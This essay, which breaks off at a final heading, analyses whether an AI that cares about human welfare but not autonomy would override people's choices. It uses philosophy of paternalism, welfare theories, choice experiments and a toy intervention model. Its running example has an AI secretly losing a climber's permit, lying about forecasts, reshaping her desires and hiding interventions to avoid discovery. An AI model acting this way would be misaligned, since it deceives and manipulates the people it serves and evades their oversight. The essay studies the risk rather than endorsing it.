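# Paternalism in an AI that cares about human welfare but not about human autonomy and consent

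## The worry about an AI that cares, and the terms it needs

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice, without her consent, for her own good. Parents do it to children, and states do it when they make motorcyclists wear helmets. A powerful AI might do it to everyone if training left it caring somewhat about human beings but little about their authority over their own lives.

Suppose a forty-year-old climber wants to attempt a dangerous winter route. She has read the accident reports, trained for two years and decided that the climb is worth the risk. An AI runs her calendar and bookings, as well as much of the world's transport. It cares about her welfare, in the sense that it steers events towards her being alive, healthy and content. It judges that she would be better off at home, so it loses her permit application and gives the last seat on the flight to someone else. She never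 finds out, and she enjoys a winter on easier hills. The AI is neither hostile nor indifferent to her, and it may be right that she was better off at home, but it acted on her welfare without taking her decision into account.

### How care for people could form in an AI

Shard theory is one account of how an AI could come to care in this way. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it as a theory of human values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a 2022 summary from the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, illustrates it with friendship. When a friend smiles, the brain's reward circuitry fires, and the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or tell a joke, become more likely to recur when the friend is nearby. After enough smiles, the person is inclined to seek the friend's company. That inclination is a shard, which is a learned influence on decisions that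 past reward formed and certain contexts activate. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Pope compares reward to a chisel. It shapes the learner's values, but the learner need not value the reward itself.

Similarly, developers who train an AI by reinforcement reward some of its behaviour, and the training algorithm strengthens the computations behind that behaviour. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, stresses how imprecise this is. When a baby first tastes a lollipop, its brain strengthens more or less everything that was active in the previous half-minute, including a response to bright red discs in the middle of the visual field. A learner therefore picks up many rough stand-ins for whatever earned the reward. An AI that developers reward for helping people might acquire some values about people, along with many others that nobody intended.

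These values then have to share one set of outputs. The overview models the larger shards as parties to a negotiation, a metaphor for several learned influences that affect the same decisions, with stronger ones counting for more. With perfect compromise, the agent would behave roughly as if it were maximising a blend of all its values. Values about humans might be only a small fraction of that blend. The overview offers the size of the stakes as reassurance, since a small fraction of everything an advanced AI could reach is still a great deal.

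Weakly held care is a value concerning humans that is only a small part of what motivates an AI. Such care could also be patchy. Pope doubts that learned values would ever merge into one consistent blend, because weighing them correctly across all future situations would probably take an exponentially large amount of computation. He expects them to stay tied to particular contexts. If so, an AI's care might be strong when it sees an injured person and almost inactive when it is planning next year's flights.

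All this is conjecture. *Shard Theory* itself rates the programme's chances as poor. Pope is hopeful that current training methods can produce good values, but concedes that the theory cannot rule out bad ones, since some humans are evil. In *But why would the AI kill us*, Nate Soares describes the expectation that an AI would care "at least a tiny bit" as a common intuition, but he does not share it, and he regards making an AI care about people as an unsolved problem. He discusses horses, which have outlasted their economic use because some humans like having them around. People who keep horses mostly mean them well, but they decide where the horses live without asking them. The worry about paternalism assumes that an AI would have some care of this sort.

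### What the care is about

A learning system can only value what it can recognise. In the terms of *Shard Theory*, a network cannot contain a shard that responds to a feature the network does not represent. The AI's care for the climber therefore depends on a care concept, its learned idea of what is good for the people it cares about.

Such a concept can be incomplete even when the AI's knowledge is complete. Pope describes research on language models whose general training had already given them a sound internal representation of whether one sentence logically implies another. Researchers then trained the models further to classify sentence pairs by that relation. Fairly often, the models instead relied on a cruder cue, such as how many words the two sentences shared. They classified the training examples correctly but failed on new kinds of pairs. Which cue they used depended on the examples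 in the further training. Similarly, an AI could understand consent and be able to explain it, while caring instead about health, safety and a cheerful tone of voice. Classifying sentences is very different from caring about people, so the research shows only that a system can have a concept and fail to act on it.

How much such a gap would matter depends partly on whether value is fragile. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "fragility of value" claim is that a future optimised for human values with one important part missing could lose nearly all its worth. Pope mentions boredom as Yudkowsky's example of such a part.

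### Welfare, autonomy and consent

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* that people who defend paternalism usually have someone's physical and psychological condition in mind, and want to prevent death, misery or painful emotional states. Welfare covers more than that, since friendship, achievement and perhaps being in charge of one's own life may also make a life go better, though philosophers disagree about the last of these.

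A person has autonomy when she decides how to live based on her own values and no one else makes the decision for her. This differs from freedom of movement. If a friend lies to the climber about the weather and she stays home, she is still free to leave, but the friend has made the decision for her.

Consent is a person's permission for an act that would otherwise wrong her, and it makes the act acceptable. For example, a surgeon may cut a patient open if she consents. A person can also consent in advance. Dworkin's 1971 essay *Paternalism*, which has the same title as the encyclopedia entry, recalls Odysseus, who told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. If the climber had once asked the AI to block any winter booking she made within a month of a bereavement, blocking one would carry out her own instruction.

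Approval after the fact is different from consent. Dworkin describes a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will one day see the sense in them, and he uses the term "future-oriented consent", but the child has not permitted anything when the parent acts. The climber's pleasant winter is not permission either, because she does not know there was anything to permit.

### The conditions of paternalism

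In 1971 Dworkin defined paternalism, roughly, as interference with a person's liberty of action for reasons that refer only to that person's own good, and his examples were mostly laws. His analysis in the encyclopedia is broader. Someone acts paternalistically towards another person, by doing or omitting something, when

- the act or omission interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy;
- the other has not consented to it;
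- the one who interferes does so only because he believes it will improve the other's welfare, or will in some way promote her interests, values or good.

Dworkin's definition requires an absence of consent rather than a refusal, so it covers people who are unaware of what someone is doing to them. It also requires only a belief that the person will benefit, so an AI that misjudged the danger of the climb would be as paternalistic toward the climber as one that judged it correctly.

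Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, uses a similar definition with two additions that suit an AI. He counts interference with a person's decision-making as paternalistic, as well as limits on her liberty. He also includes acts that show indifference to her values, preferences or desires, as well as acts that go against them. An AI whose concept of care leaves out autonomy might not want to defy the climber, but it would give her decision no weight.

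### Soft and hard, means and ends

Suppose an avalanche swept the route yesterday and the climber has not heard. Dworkin illustrates this with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge, whom nobody can warn because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold the man back to find out whether he knows about the damage, but would let him go if he knows and still wants to cross, even in order to die. A hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes permissible to hold him even then. Dworkin presents these as views about when interference is justified. *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, a law article on the definition of hard paternalism, applies the same labels to acts, depending on whether the restricted conduct is substantially voluntary.

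On either usage, soft paternalism interferes only with choices that are uninformed or involuntary, while hard paternalism also interferes with informed, voluntary choices. An AI that delays the climber at the trailhead until it has told her about the avalanche is practicing soft paternalism. It would be hard paternalism if she already knew the risks and the AI deliberately lost her permit.

Paternalism can also be divided by whether it corrects a person's means or her ends. A man who jumps from a window because he believes he will float to the ground has chosen a means that will defeat his own ends. If another man jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, anyone who stops him is overruling an end. Dworkin calls paternalism about means "weak" and paternalism about ends "strong", but the law article uses the same two words for soft and hard paternalism, so it is safer to avoid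 them. If the climber wants to reach the summit and come home but has packed a frayed rope, an AI that swaps the rope corrects her means. If she wants the climb partly because it is dangerous, an AI that arranges a safer life for her replaces her ends.

Many cases fall between these. Dworkin imagines a motorist who knows the accident statistics and values his safety, but still finds a seat belt more trouble than it is worth. Dworkin thinks that someone with ordinary life plans who makes this choice is weighing things irrationally, and would admit as much after a serious crash. The dispute is over how much safety the man should give up for convenience. An AI could describe almost any override as a small correction to how someone weighs things. Dworkin does not extend the argument to mountain climbing. He notes that a seat belt hardly affects the driving, whereas a ban on climbing would take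 away an activity that may be central to a person's conception of who he is.

An AI might also appeal to the climber's own deeper values. Ben-Moshe discusses a patient, Mr R., who is paralysed from the neck down after a riding accident. With full capacity to decide, he tells his wife that he wants his ventilator disconnected. Two years earlier he had told her that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern who wants to refuse the request because Mr R. "is not himself" is judging it by Mr R.'s own standard. A physician who transfuses a Jehovah's Witness because society thinks such beliefs mistaken is using a standard from outside the patient. Ben-Moshe finds the intern's "internal" paternalism easier to justify than the physician's "external" kind, but he counts both as paternalism because both go against the patient's present judgement. An AI with twenty years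 of the climber's letters would have plenty of material for an internal argument against her decision.

### Interference without force

None of this requires coercion. Dworkin lists lying and withholding information a person has a right to as clear cases of interference, and Ben-Moshe includes manipulation in general.

The lost permit removes an option, and the climber has no reason to suspect that anyone removed it. The AI could also leave her options alone and control what she knows, by forecasting a storm that is not coming or by failing to mention four clear days in February. Or it could change what she wants. Over a year, it could fill her reading with sea kayaking and make her old climbing partners slightly harder to reach, so that by December she no longer wants to go. The AI would never have stopped her from doing what she wanted at the time, but it would still have interfered with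 how she decides, without asking her and for her own good, which is enough for paternalism on Ben-Moshe's definition.

This last method goes beyond the "nudges" that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommend to governments and employers, such as placing fruit at eye level in a cafeteria or enrolling staff in a pension plan they can easily leave. A nudge changes how options appear without forbidding any or changing economic incentives much. Thaler and Sunstein say it also aims at the person's good as she sees it. By contrast, the AI that turns a climber into a kayaker gives her a goal she did not have. The line between nudging people and changing their goals is not sharp, since Sunstein's own list of nudges runs from reminders and GPS devices to subliminal messages about healthy food.

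It can be hard to say whether an act interferes with anyone. Dworkin leaves it open whether a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a possibly suicidal husband limits his liberty or his autonomy. He is more inclined to see no interference when a father who doubts one child's financial sense leaves her share to a sibling to manage, since she had no claim to the inheritance. An AI that only declines to help plan the climb resembles that father, provided the climber can plan it some other way. If the AI controls every flight and every forecast, its refusal has the effect of a ban. Telling the climber that the route is a bad idea, and arguing the point with true information, is not paternalism because it leaves the decision with her.

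### Restrictions with other motives

The AI could have lost the same permit for a different reason. Perhaps mountain rescues tie up aircraft that it wants for its own projects, or people who stay in cities are easier for it to manage. An AI that restricts people for its own convenience is not being paternalistic, even if the restrictions keep them safe. A rough test is whether it would still lose the permit if the climb were harmless to her but just as much of a nuisance to the AI. If it would, care for her is not the reason.

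Protecting third parties is also different from paternalism. If the climber is likely to knock rocks onto a party below, the AI that stops her is preventing harm to people who never agreed to the danger. Legislators often mix this kind of reason with concern for a person's own good. Dworkin cites a decision in which Rhode Island's supreme court upheld a helmet law because injured riders might need public support. He thought the reasoning dubious, but it justified the law on grounds other than the rider's own good. He also does not count as paternalistic those rules that enforce what a group already wants, such as a cap on working hours that every employee favours but each has a reason to break. The same would apply to a limit on the number of climbers if the climbers wanted it and needed someone to enforce it.

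Some paternalism looks like the protection of others. Instead of blocking the climber, the AI might stop her guide from leading the climb. This restricts the guide's liberty to protect the climber, who accepted the risk willingly. Dworkin calls this "impure" paternalism and suggests that it may need a stronger justification than the pure kind, because the restriction on the guide isn't even for his own good.

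A single act can also have mixed motives, and Dworkin asks whether the "only" in his definition is too strict. It probably is for an AI of the kind that shard theory describes, which would rarely act from one value alone. Such an AI might make the climber's permit vanish partly for her sake and partly for the sake of the aircraft. It makes more sense to call the act paternalistic to the extent that care for her produced it.

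## Whether being free to choose is part of a good life

Suppose the AI loses the climber's permit purely out of care for her. Whether this makes her life better depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers disagree about that. Two AIs that cared about her equally could still treat her very differently if they had learned different ideas of what is good for her.

### Pleasure, and Mill's two arguments

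Hedonism is the view that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and is free of pain. Darwall (2006) explains in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* that autonomy has only instrumental value under the hedonism of the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. People who choose for themselves may end up with more pleasure, and they may enjoy choosing, but only the pleasure counts, and it would count just as much if it came from something else.

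A hedonist AI would therefore consider how the climber will feel over the winter. It might let her go if it expected the joy of the summit to be worth the risk. Otherwise, it would have a reason to act in secret, since she would feel no resentment if she never heard about the permit. If she likes making decisions, it could offer her a choice of four safe hills, and the fact that the AI had picked them would make no difference to her welfare.

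John Stuart Mill gave two arguments for leaving people alone, and a hedonist can accept the first. In *On Liberty* (1859) he held that people usually know their own good best, because they know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than any outsider does. Outsiders who interfere will therefore probably get it wrong. The climber knows what fear is like for her and how quickly easy hills bore her. But Mill was thinking of a public that applies general rules to people it has never met. An AI that has read twenty years of her letters may have a more accurate record than her own memory of how past expeditions left her feeling, and Mill's argument protects her less as the AI becomes more capable.

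Mill's second argument, which does not depend on who knows best, is that judgement and foresight develop only through use, like muscles, and that living by one's own plan is one of the elements of well-being. The first claim is about consequences, since a climber who never makes a serious decision will get worse at making them. The second is about what happiness consists of. Darwall reads Mill as treating autonomy as part of a person's happiness, perhaps through a distinctive kind of pleasure that includes it. An AI that had learned Mill's view would count the lost permit as a harm to the climber even if the climber never found out, though the argument does not establish how large the harm is.

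### Getting what one wants

On a desire theory, a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants, so autonomy matters to her welfare through her desires. The climber wants to attempt the route, so an AI that had learned the simplest version of the theory would file her application on time and hold the seat for her. It would do the same if an avalanche had swept the route yesterday and she had not heard. The usual problem with the simplest version is that people want things because of false beliefs, and getting them can be a disaster.

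Many desire theorists therefore count only informed desires, the ones a person would have if she knew the relevant facts and thought clearly about them. This handles the avalanche case, but the climber cannot consult a fully informed version of herself, so someone has to estimate what that version would want. An AI might claim to do this better than she can. It could then treat her actual decision as evidence about her informed desires, and set that decision aside when it thinks it has better evidence.

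How much control she loses this way depends on what "informed" includes. If it means knowing the accident rate, the forecast and the state of the snow, she already knows most of it, and an honest AI should conclude that she would still want to go. Some versions also require vividly imagining things like frostbite or her parents' grief. People would abandon most plans if they vividly imagined everything that could go wrong, and the AI would be choosing which possibilities to dwell on. It could end up replacing her aims instead of just correcting her beliefs.

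An AI could also satisfy desires by changing them. If it slowly turned a climber into someone who prefers kayaking, she would get what she wants when she kayaks. A desire theorist might reply that her old desire to climb still counts, or that desires someone else planted do not count. The second reply relies on autonomy to decide which desires matter.

Darwall objects more generally that what a person wants, even autonomously and rationally, can differ from what benefits her. Environmentalists work for results that may come long after they are dead, and it is hard to believe that those results benefit them in proportion to how much they care. Similarly, the climber might want to finish a route that killed her old partner, and think her own comfort beside the point. Darwall proposes instead that a person's welfare is what it would be rational to want for her, for her own sake, out of sympathetic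 concern. He agrees that autonomy is part of an adult's well-being, so an AI that cared in this way would want the climber to have room for her own decisions, and would also want her to survive. Darwall suspects that preference theories owe their appeal to the idea that people have a claim to something like a vote on matters that concern them, which is separate from what benefits them.

### One good among several

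Objective-list theories hold that certain things are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. The philosopher James Griffin's list of what makes a life valuable includes accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment, deep personal relationships and autonomy. An AI that had learned such a list would count taking the decision away from the climber as a loss, even if she never missed it. It would also count her death as a loss, because it would end her friendships and every later choice.

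In *Autonomy and intervention* (1995), John Kultgen calls autonomy a basic good that nobody should abridge without good reason. But he argues that it is not the only good, and that people who care about others must sometimes intervene to provide important benefits or to protect them from grave harm, which would certainly include a fall on a winter route.

Two AIs with the same list could still disagree about how much losing the permit harms the climber. Darwall distinguishes having the capacity to live by one's own values from successfully exercising it. If the list includes only the capacity, she loses almost nothing, because she can still make decisions as well as before. If it includes the exercise, she loses something whenever someone quietly reverses one of her decisions, and most when the decision was close to her deepest values.

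The AIs might also rank the goods differently. Griffin thought that enough of one value could sometimes outrank any amount of another. An AI that ranked autonomy over comfort in this way would never take a major decision away from the climber to give her a more pleasant winter, though it might do so to save her life. An AI that gave autonomy only ordinary weight would leave her permit alone if the route were moderately dangerous, but deliberately lose it if the route were very dangerous.

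### Happiness that is informed and autonomous

L. W. Sumner holds that welfare is authentic happiness. People are happy when they are satisfied with their lives by their own standards, and their happiness is authentic only if it is informed and autonomous. Satisfaction is not informed if it depends on ignorance of something that would matter to the person, such as a spouse's long deception. It is not autonomous if it comes from manipulation or indoctrination, or from having learned to expect very little.

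On Sumner's theory, the climber's contentment with her winter does not show that she is well off if she would be furious to learn that the AI lost her application. The kayaker's contentment is even weaker evidence, because someone else produced the standards by which she judges her life. An AI that had learned this theory would have little reason to deceive people or reshape what they want, since the happiness it produced that way would not count toward their welfare. It would also have to listen to people, because Sumner treats a person's own assessment of her life as authoritative unless there is reason to doubt that it is informed and autonomous.

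Open interference is different. Suppose the AI tells the climber in November that it will not let her fly, and explains why. She is angry for a month. By April, fully informed and judging by her own standards, she is glad to be alive and thinks the winter went well. Sumner's two conditions do not disqualify that happiness, because they concern how she came to be satisfied, and someone can block a person's choice without corrupting her judgement of the result. The AI would still have to count her anger and any lasting sense of being managed. But it could regard the interference as a benefit she would later appreciate, much like the parent's wager in Dworkin's account of future-oriented consent.

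### What people will pay to choose

If Mill's second argument is right, people gain something from choosing besides the results. This is hard to test in ordinary life, because choosing usually brings better results too. Someone who orders her own dinner, for example, is more likely to get food she likes. Economists have therefore designed experiments that separate the value of choosing from the value of the results.

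In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let people bet on themselves or on a partner. Their 2012 working paper of the same title describes the procedure, which they ran mostly with students at the University of Delaware. Each participant looked for fifteen seconds at each logic question that she or her partner would later answer, and estimated the chance that whoever answered it would get it right. She then chose ten times between a bet that paid $20 if she answered one question correctly and a bet that paid $20 if her partner answered a different one correctly. She could see her earlier estimates, so she could tell when they made betting on herself the worse choice.

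Given those estimates, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4 percent of the decisions, but participants did so in 64.9 percent. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings from the bets to keep control. Overconfidence cannot explain the gap, because the 56.4 percent figure is already based on each person's own beliefs.

Participants varied a lot around the average. In the working paper, the most common premium was zero, a little over a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some preferred to depend on their partner. In an extra condition, 22 participants chose after seeing the questions and never estimated any odds. They bet on themselves more often, which suggests that seeing the probabilities on the screen had made the others less likely to do so.

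Owens and colleagues distinguish two reasons a person might lose money, and the difference matters for informed-desire theories. It is easy to say that she is worse off if she loses money because she overrates her own ability, but much less clear that she has lost anything overall if she loses the same amount because she wants the outcome to depend on her. An AI that watched the climber turn down a safer, guided ascent would face the same question. It could give her facts that correct a mistaken belief about her skill, but no fact would correct a wish to do the climb herself.

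Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a method for separating the value people place on the right to make a decision that also affects someone else from the payoff that right brings. The large majority of their subjects valued the right for its own sake. FORRT's entry of the same name in an online atlas of replications lists one repetition, by Buffat and colleagues in 2023, which closely replicated the results for individuals. But since these decisions also affected other people, some subjects may have enjoyed power over others as well as control over their own lives.

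A newer experiment comes closer to the climber's situation. In *Choosing (not to) choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) asked each participant to make ten choices between pairs of lotteries, adjusting the prizes until they found two she valued about equally. They then asked how much she would pay to pick between those two herself rather than have another person pick for her. Since she had no reason to prefer either lottery, any payment had to be for making the choice herself.

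Among 1,422 people recruited online from around the world, 53.8 percent would pay to choose, 19.1 percent would pay nothing either way, and 27.1 percent would pay to have someone else choose. On average, the first group offered 14 percent of the lottery's expected value and the last group offered 9 percent. Averaged across everyone, choosing was worth about 5 percent of the expected value. The method depends on finding pairs that people value equally, so Freundt and colleagues checked the half of the sample whose choices were most consistent, where the average was 5.6 percent.

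Why people pay to choose for themselves is less settled. In Freundt and colleagues' experiment, the average payment fell by half when the alternative was a coin toss instead of another person's decision, so people seem to have been paying partly to avoid having someone else decide. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, tested three possible motives in France and Japan: independence from others, power and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect. The tasks differed, which may explain the disagreement. Neither a coin toss nor a stranger who picks a lottery with very little information is much like an AI that has studied the climber for years and acts on its view of her good.

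In *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, Freundt and Herz found that the preference for making one's own choices was widespread in general-population samples from nine countries, though it differed starkly between them. Within countries, it was stronger among people who placed a higher value on self-reliance and personal identity.

People also value freedom for others. In *Freedom counts* (2025), a survey of 4,902 people in ten countries, participants compared sets of options for other people, and an overwhelming majority valued freedom itself. A large majority judged how much freedom a set offered by the number of options in it. An AI that learned this rule could take away one winter route, add ten kayaking trips and count the climber as freer.

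### When people would rather be told

Making a decision can be a burden, as it is for the 27 percent who pay to avoid choosing. In *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life*, Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig (2020) looked for this in people who face hard choices with an expert's help. In the first of six experiments, 196 visitors to Chicago parks imagined being a patient choosing between two procedures, neither clearly better. The doctor explained the risks to everyone, then told half of them that the choice was theirs and recommended one procedure to the other half. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the doctor who made a recommendation 4.58 for helpfulness and the doctor who left the choice to the patient 4.04. They rated the two doctors about equally ethical.

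Later experiments ruled out some simple explanations. When 802 people read about a medical choice, 67.5 percent of those who saw both kinds of doctor side by side preferred the one who made a recommendation to the one who left the choice open. The pattern held when the imagined patient had not asked for a recommendation. It also held when the doctor who left the choice open had first taken the patient through similar cases, although this narrowed the gap in helpfulness. In a pilot survey, 127 physicians were split almost evenly on which approach patients would like better.

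Kassirer and colleagues use "paternalistic" more loosely than Dworkin does, applying it to a doctor who recommends an option but leaves the decision to the patient. They say they are not claiming that people want coercive paternalism. Their results show that people facing a hard decision often want to know what an expert would do, which is very different from wanting the expert to obstruct their choice. In one experiment, though, more than nine in ten of those who received a recommendation said they would follow it, so a recommendation can come close to determining what people choose.

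The sixth experiment used real money. Each of 805 people chose between two raffles after hearing from a supposed expert, whom they could pay up to ten cents. Overall, they paid no more or less when the expert recommended a raffle. People who had found the choice difficult paid more when the expert recommended one, but among those who had found it easy, this difference shrank and sometimes reversed. The climber is probably in the second group, because she made up her mind over two years. Unrequested advice from an AI might merely annoy her, but it could help a novice who is torn between two routes and doesn't know how to compare them.

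### Feeling in charge and being in charge

Psychologists have separately studied whether autonomy makes people's lives go better. Much of this research belongs to self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. They hold that autonomy is a basic psychological need. In a passage that Freundt and colleagues quote, they call it "essential for ongoing psychological growth, integrity and well-being". By autonomy they mean acting willingly, with a sense that one endorses what one is doing. A patient who follows her doctor's advice because she finds it convincing is autonomous in this sense, even though the idea came from the doctor.

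Researchers usually study this by asking people how free and self-directed they feel, and those who feel freer tend to report greater well-being. These findings fit the view that autonomy benefits people, but they cannot show by themselves that choosing is good apart from its results. People with more say over their lives may also get more of what they want, and contented people may feel freer. Freundt and colleagues argue that surveys cannot separate these effects. They also gave their participants several standard questionnaires on self-direction and control, and found no relation between the answers and how much people would pay to choose, so the questionnaires and the payments evidently measure different things.

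The questionnaires would also miss interference like the climber's. She does not know about the permit, so she would report feeling as free in January as in October. The kayaker might report feeling freer than ever. An AI that used these reports to check whether it was respecting people's autonomy would score well in both cases.

These studies support the conclusion that choosing often benefits people, and that many will give up some money for it even when they expect nothing better in return. That is a good reason to reject any idea of welfare that leaves choice out. But a payment shows what a person wants, and on Darwall's account a person can want something that does little for her welfare. The studies also don't show that autonomy always outweighs other benefits. More than 80 percent of Owens and colleagues' participants kept control when the expected cost was below some personal limit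 and gave it up when the cost was higher. The stakes were also a few dollars rather than anyone's life. Freundt and colleagues warn that the value of choosing may depend heavily on the context, so choosing to climb could be worth far more to the climber than control over any lottery. An AI that counted her autonomy as one benefit among others could accept all these findings and still decide that surviving the winter was worth more to her.

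## Why care that ignores choice would override it

An AI could believe that the climber is making a mistake and still do nothing about it, as people often do with their friends. The argument that a powerful AI would step in has five steps:

1. The AI ranks outcomes by a measure of people's welfare that gives little or no weight to whether they chose them.
2. People sometimes choose something that ranks lower on this measure than an alternative the AI could bring about.
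3. The AI can tell when this happens, and can change the outcome at little cost to its other aims.
4. Nothing else that motivates the AI opposes intervening.
5. So the AI intervenes.

None of these steps requires the AI to dislike anyone or to be wrong about what would benefit them.

The claim that people choose lower-ranked options is the easiest to accept. In a conflict case, a person's choice differs from what is best for her welfare. Most ideas of welfare allow many such cases. An AI that measured welfare in money would find one whenever someone gave up expected earnings to take a chance on her own abilities. The AI could remove some conflict cases by telling people what it knows. A climber who hears about the avalanche will probably turn back, but this climber has read the accident reports and still wants to go.

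### A model of when the AI steps in

The AI's decision fits in one line. It intervenes in a choice when

w × (D − λ) > c

D is how much the AI expects the intervention to improve the person's welfare. λ (lambda) is the weight it puts on leaving her choice alone, in the same units. w is the strength of its care relative to everything else it values, and c is how much intervening sets back those other values. Rearranged, the condition for intervening is D > λ + c/w. Only λ reflects regard for her choice, since c/w is just the setback to the AI's other values relative to the strength of its care.

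All the numbers in this model are invented. Suppose the climber plans to stay up late before work (D = 0.5), skip a month of physiotherapy (D = 2), leave a secure job (D = 6) and attempt the winter route (D = 40). The AI's care is weak (w = 0.01).

| Cost of intervening (c) | Weight on choice (λ) | AI intervenes if D is above | Choices it overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 | the climb |
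| 0.001 | 0 | 0.1 | all four |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1.1 | physiotherapy, job, climb |
| 0.001 | 10 | 10.1 | the climb |
| 0.001 | a constraint | no value of D | none |

At the higher cost, an AI that gives her choices no weight still leaves three of the four alone, so an observer might think it respected her. When the cost falls to 0.001, it overrides all four, although its care for her and its opinion of her plans haven't changed. At that lower cost, a small weight on choice protects only her late nights, and a weight of 10 protects everything except the climb. A constraint, which rules out an act regardless of the good it would do, protects the climb as well.

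Weak care therefore protects people's choices only while c, the burden of intervening, is high. The threshold depends on c/w, so dividing c by 100 lowers it as much as multiplying w, the strength of the AI's care, by 100. If w were 0.0001, an AI with λ = 0 would override nothing at c = 0.1, but it would block the climb at c = 0.001 and override all four choices at c = 0.00001.

Some people expect AI care to be much weaker than that. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* collects an exchange between Soares and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Christiano thinks humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of any weaker creatures that exist, and he sees little reason to be confident that AIs would be far less kind. If w were one millionth, the AI would block the climb if it had to give up less than 0.00004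 to do so. That is very little, but an AI that already handles the climber's bookings might give up even less by losing one application.

Another contributor to the same discussion argues that an AI would ignore people entirely, because just working out how much sunlight to spare for humanity would probably use more resources than the sunlight was worth. Such an AI would not interfere with people by losing their permits, but the contributor concludes that humanity would die of neglect. The same follows from the model. With w = 0.01, a rescue that gained the climber 40 and lost the AI 0.5 would not be worthwhile to the AI, even if she begged for it.

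It also matters whether the AI's care is weak or incomplete. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, distinguishes giving an AI some humanlike values from giving it all of them at a low weight. In the second case, the AI would have a small w and a reasonable λ. If its care left out choice, λ would be zero, and strengthening that care would only make the AI intervene more.

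Even a reasonable λ can fail to protect the climber's choices if the AI gains from intervening. Suppose people who stay at home leave aircraft free for the AI's own projects, so that each intervention brings those projects a net benefit of 0.2. The cost of intervening is then −0.2, and with w = 0.01 and λ = 10 the threshold falls to −10. The AI would override all four choices, as well as some that were good for the climber. Its regard for her choices is part of its care for her, so when that care is weak, its other aims can easily outweigh both. She would lose the climb even though the interference was only partly paternalistic.

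The AI's other values might also change what it does for people. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI that wants to preserve humanity with humans who want to preserve nature. Even keen conservationists might remove mosquitoes that kill children, or parasites that cause agony, if they could. Similarly, If Anyone Builds It suggests that an AI that liked having humans around would probably want to change them in some ways.

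### When the AI knows better

An AI with no regard for choice might still leave people alone if interfering usually made them worse off. Control over one's own life is useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different ideas of welfare can agree that it is good. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether people's values will come to agree, lists autonomy with health and wealth as goods that serve many different goals. But it predicts that this kind of agreement will break down.

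In the model, the usefulness of choosing lowers D but leaves λ at zero. D rises again as the AI comes to know people better than they know themselves.

Doubt about its own judgement would make the AI more cautious, but perhaps not enough to stop it from overriding a person's choice. Suppose it thinks that keeping the climber in her secure job has a 70 percent chance of improving her welfare by 6 and a 30 percent chance of reducing it by 4. The expected gain is 4.2 − 1.2 = 3, so the AI still intervenes if intervening has only small drawbacks. If better data raised its confidence to 90 percent, the expected gain would rise to 5. The AI could also ask her what she thinks, but she has already decided, and it would treat her answer as more evidence about her welfare.

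Mill argued that judgement develops only through use. This holds however much the AI knows, so an AI that cared about the climber's judgement would want her to use it. But she could practise on decisions that hardly matter. The AI might let her stay up late, skip physiotherapy and learn from the results, while it kept her in her job and off the mountain. Parents often do something similar with small children, but they expect the children to take over the big decisions eventually.

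Free choices can also show the AI where it is wrong about welfare, as when people it expected to suffer in the mountains come home delighted. This is a good reason to let some people climb, but not necessarily this climber, and the AI could stop allowing climbs once it had learned enough. People may also work harder at plans they regard as their own, but an AI could get that benefit by planting an idea and letting the climber think it was hers.

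So an AI that valued autonomy only for its benefits would have reasons to leave people some freedom for a long time. Those reasons would be weakest for the highest-stakes decisions, where it would expect to gain most by interfering. They would also weaken as the AI found other ways to get the same benefits.

### Resentment and the power to act on it

People hate being managed, so an AI that cared about their welfare would have to count their anger as a loss. Suppose it considers stopping the climber from leaving her job, with D = 6, and expects her anger to reduce her welfare by 4 if she finds out. Intervening openly would be worth 2. Intervening secretly, with a 5 percent chance of discovery, would reduce the expected loss from her anger to 0.2 and be worth 5.8, so her anger gives the AI a much stronger reason to hide the intervention than to abandon it.

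If the story became public, the AI could face more than one person's anger. Millions of people might stop trusting it with their bookings, and some might try to shut it down. An AI that depended on their cooperation would have to weigh those consequences by the chance of discovery, and might well decide to leave her alone. This protection depends on people being able to find out what the AI did and do something about it.

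One answer in the same discussion argues that modern ideas of caring improved because generations of people who received bad care pushed back, and often had the power to make their carers listen. It suggests that a medieval person with superintelligent power would probably make life miserable for their loved ones, and adds that no known way of training AI involves as much pushback. This is a conjecture about history, and the answer offers no evidence that power mattered more than sympathy or argument, for example. Still, it explains why resentment might restrain an employer or a husband but not an AI that nobody can resist.

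Christiano is more optimistic about care itself. He thinks that if ordinary people were trying to help some creatures and saw that the creatures hated it, they would try another way. Most people would consult those they wanted to help, and trying to respect someone's preferences often involves ideas like autonomy and self-determination. If an AI cared in this way, the argument would fail at its first step, because the AI's idea of helping would already give weight to choice.

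Soares replies that the creatures might never object. He imagines beings whose preferences aren't very consistent, so they endorse each small step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Like them, the climber who gradually becomes a kayaker never complains, so an AI that watched for complaints would keep changing her. Christiano's point is a reason to doubt that an AI would keep openly dragging people off mountains, since it would get plenty of complaints and might change its approach. It is a weaker reason to doubt that an AI would interfere in ways people don't notice or learn to like.

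### Values that nobody maximises

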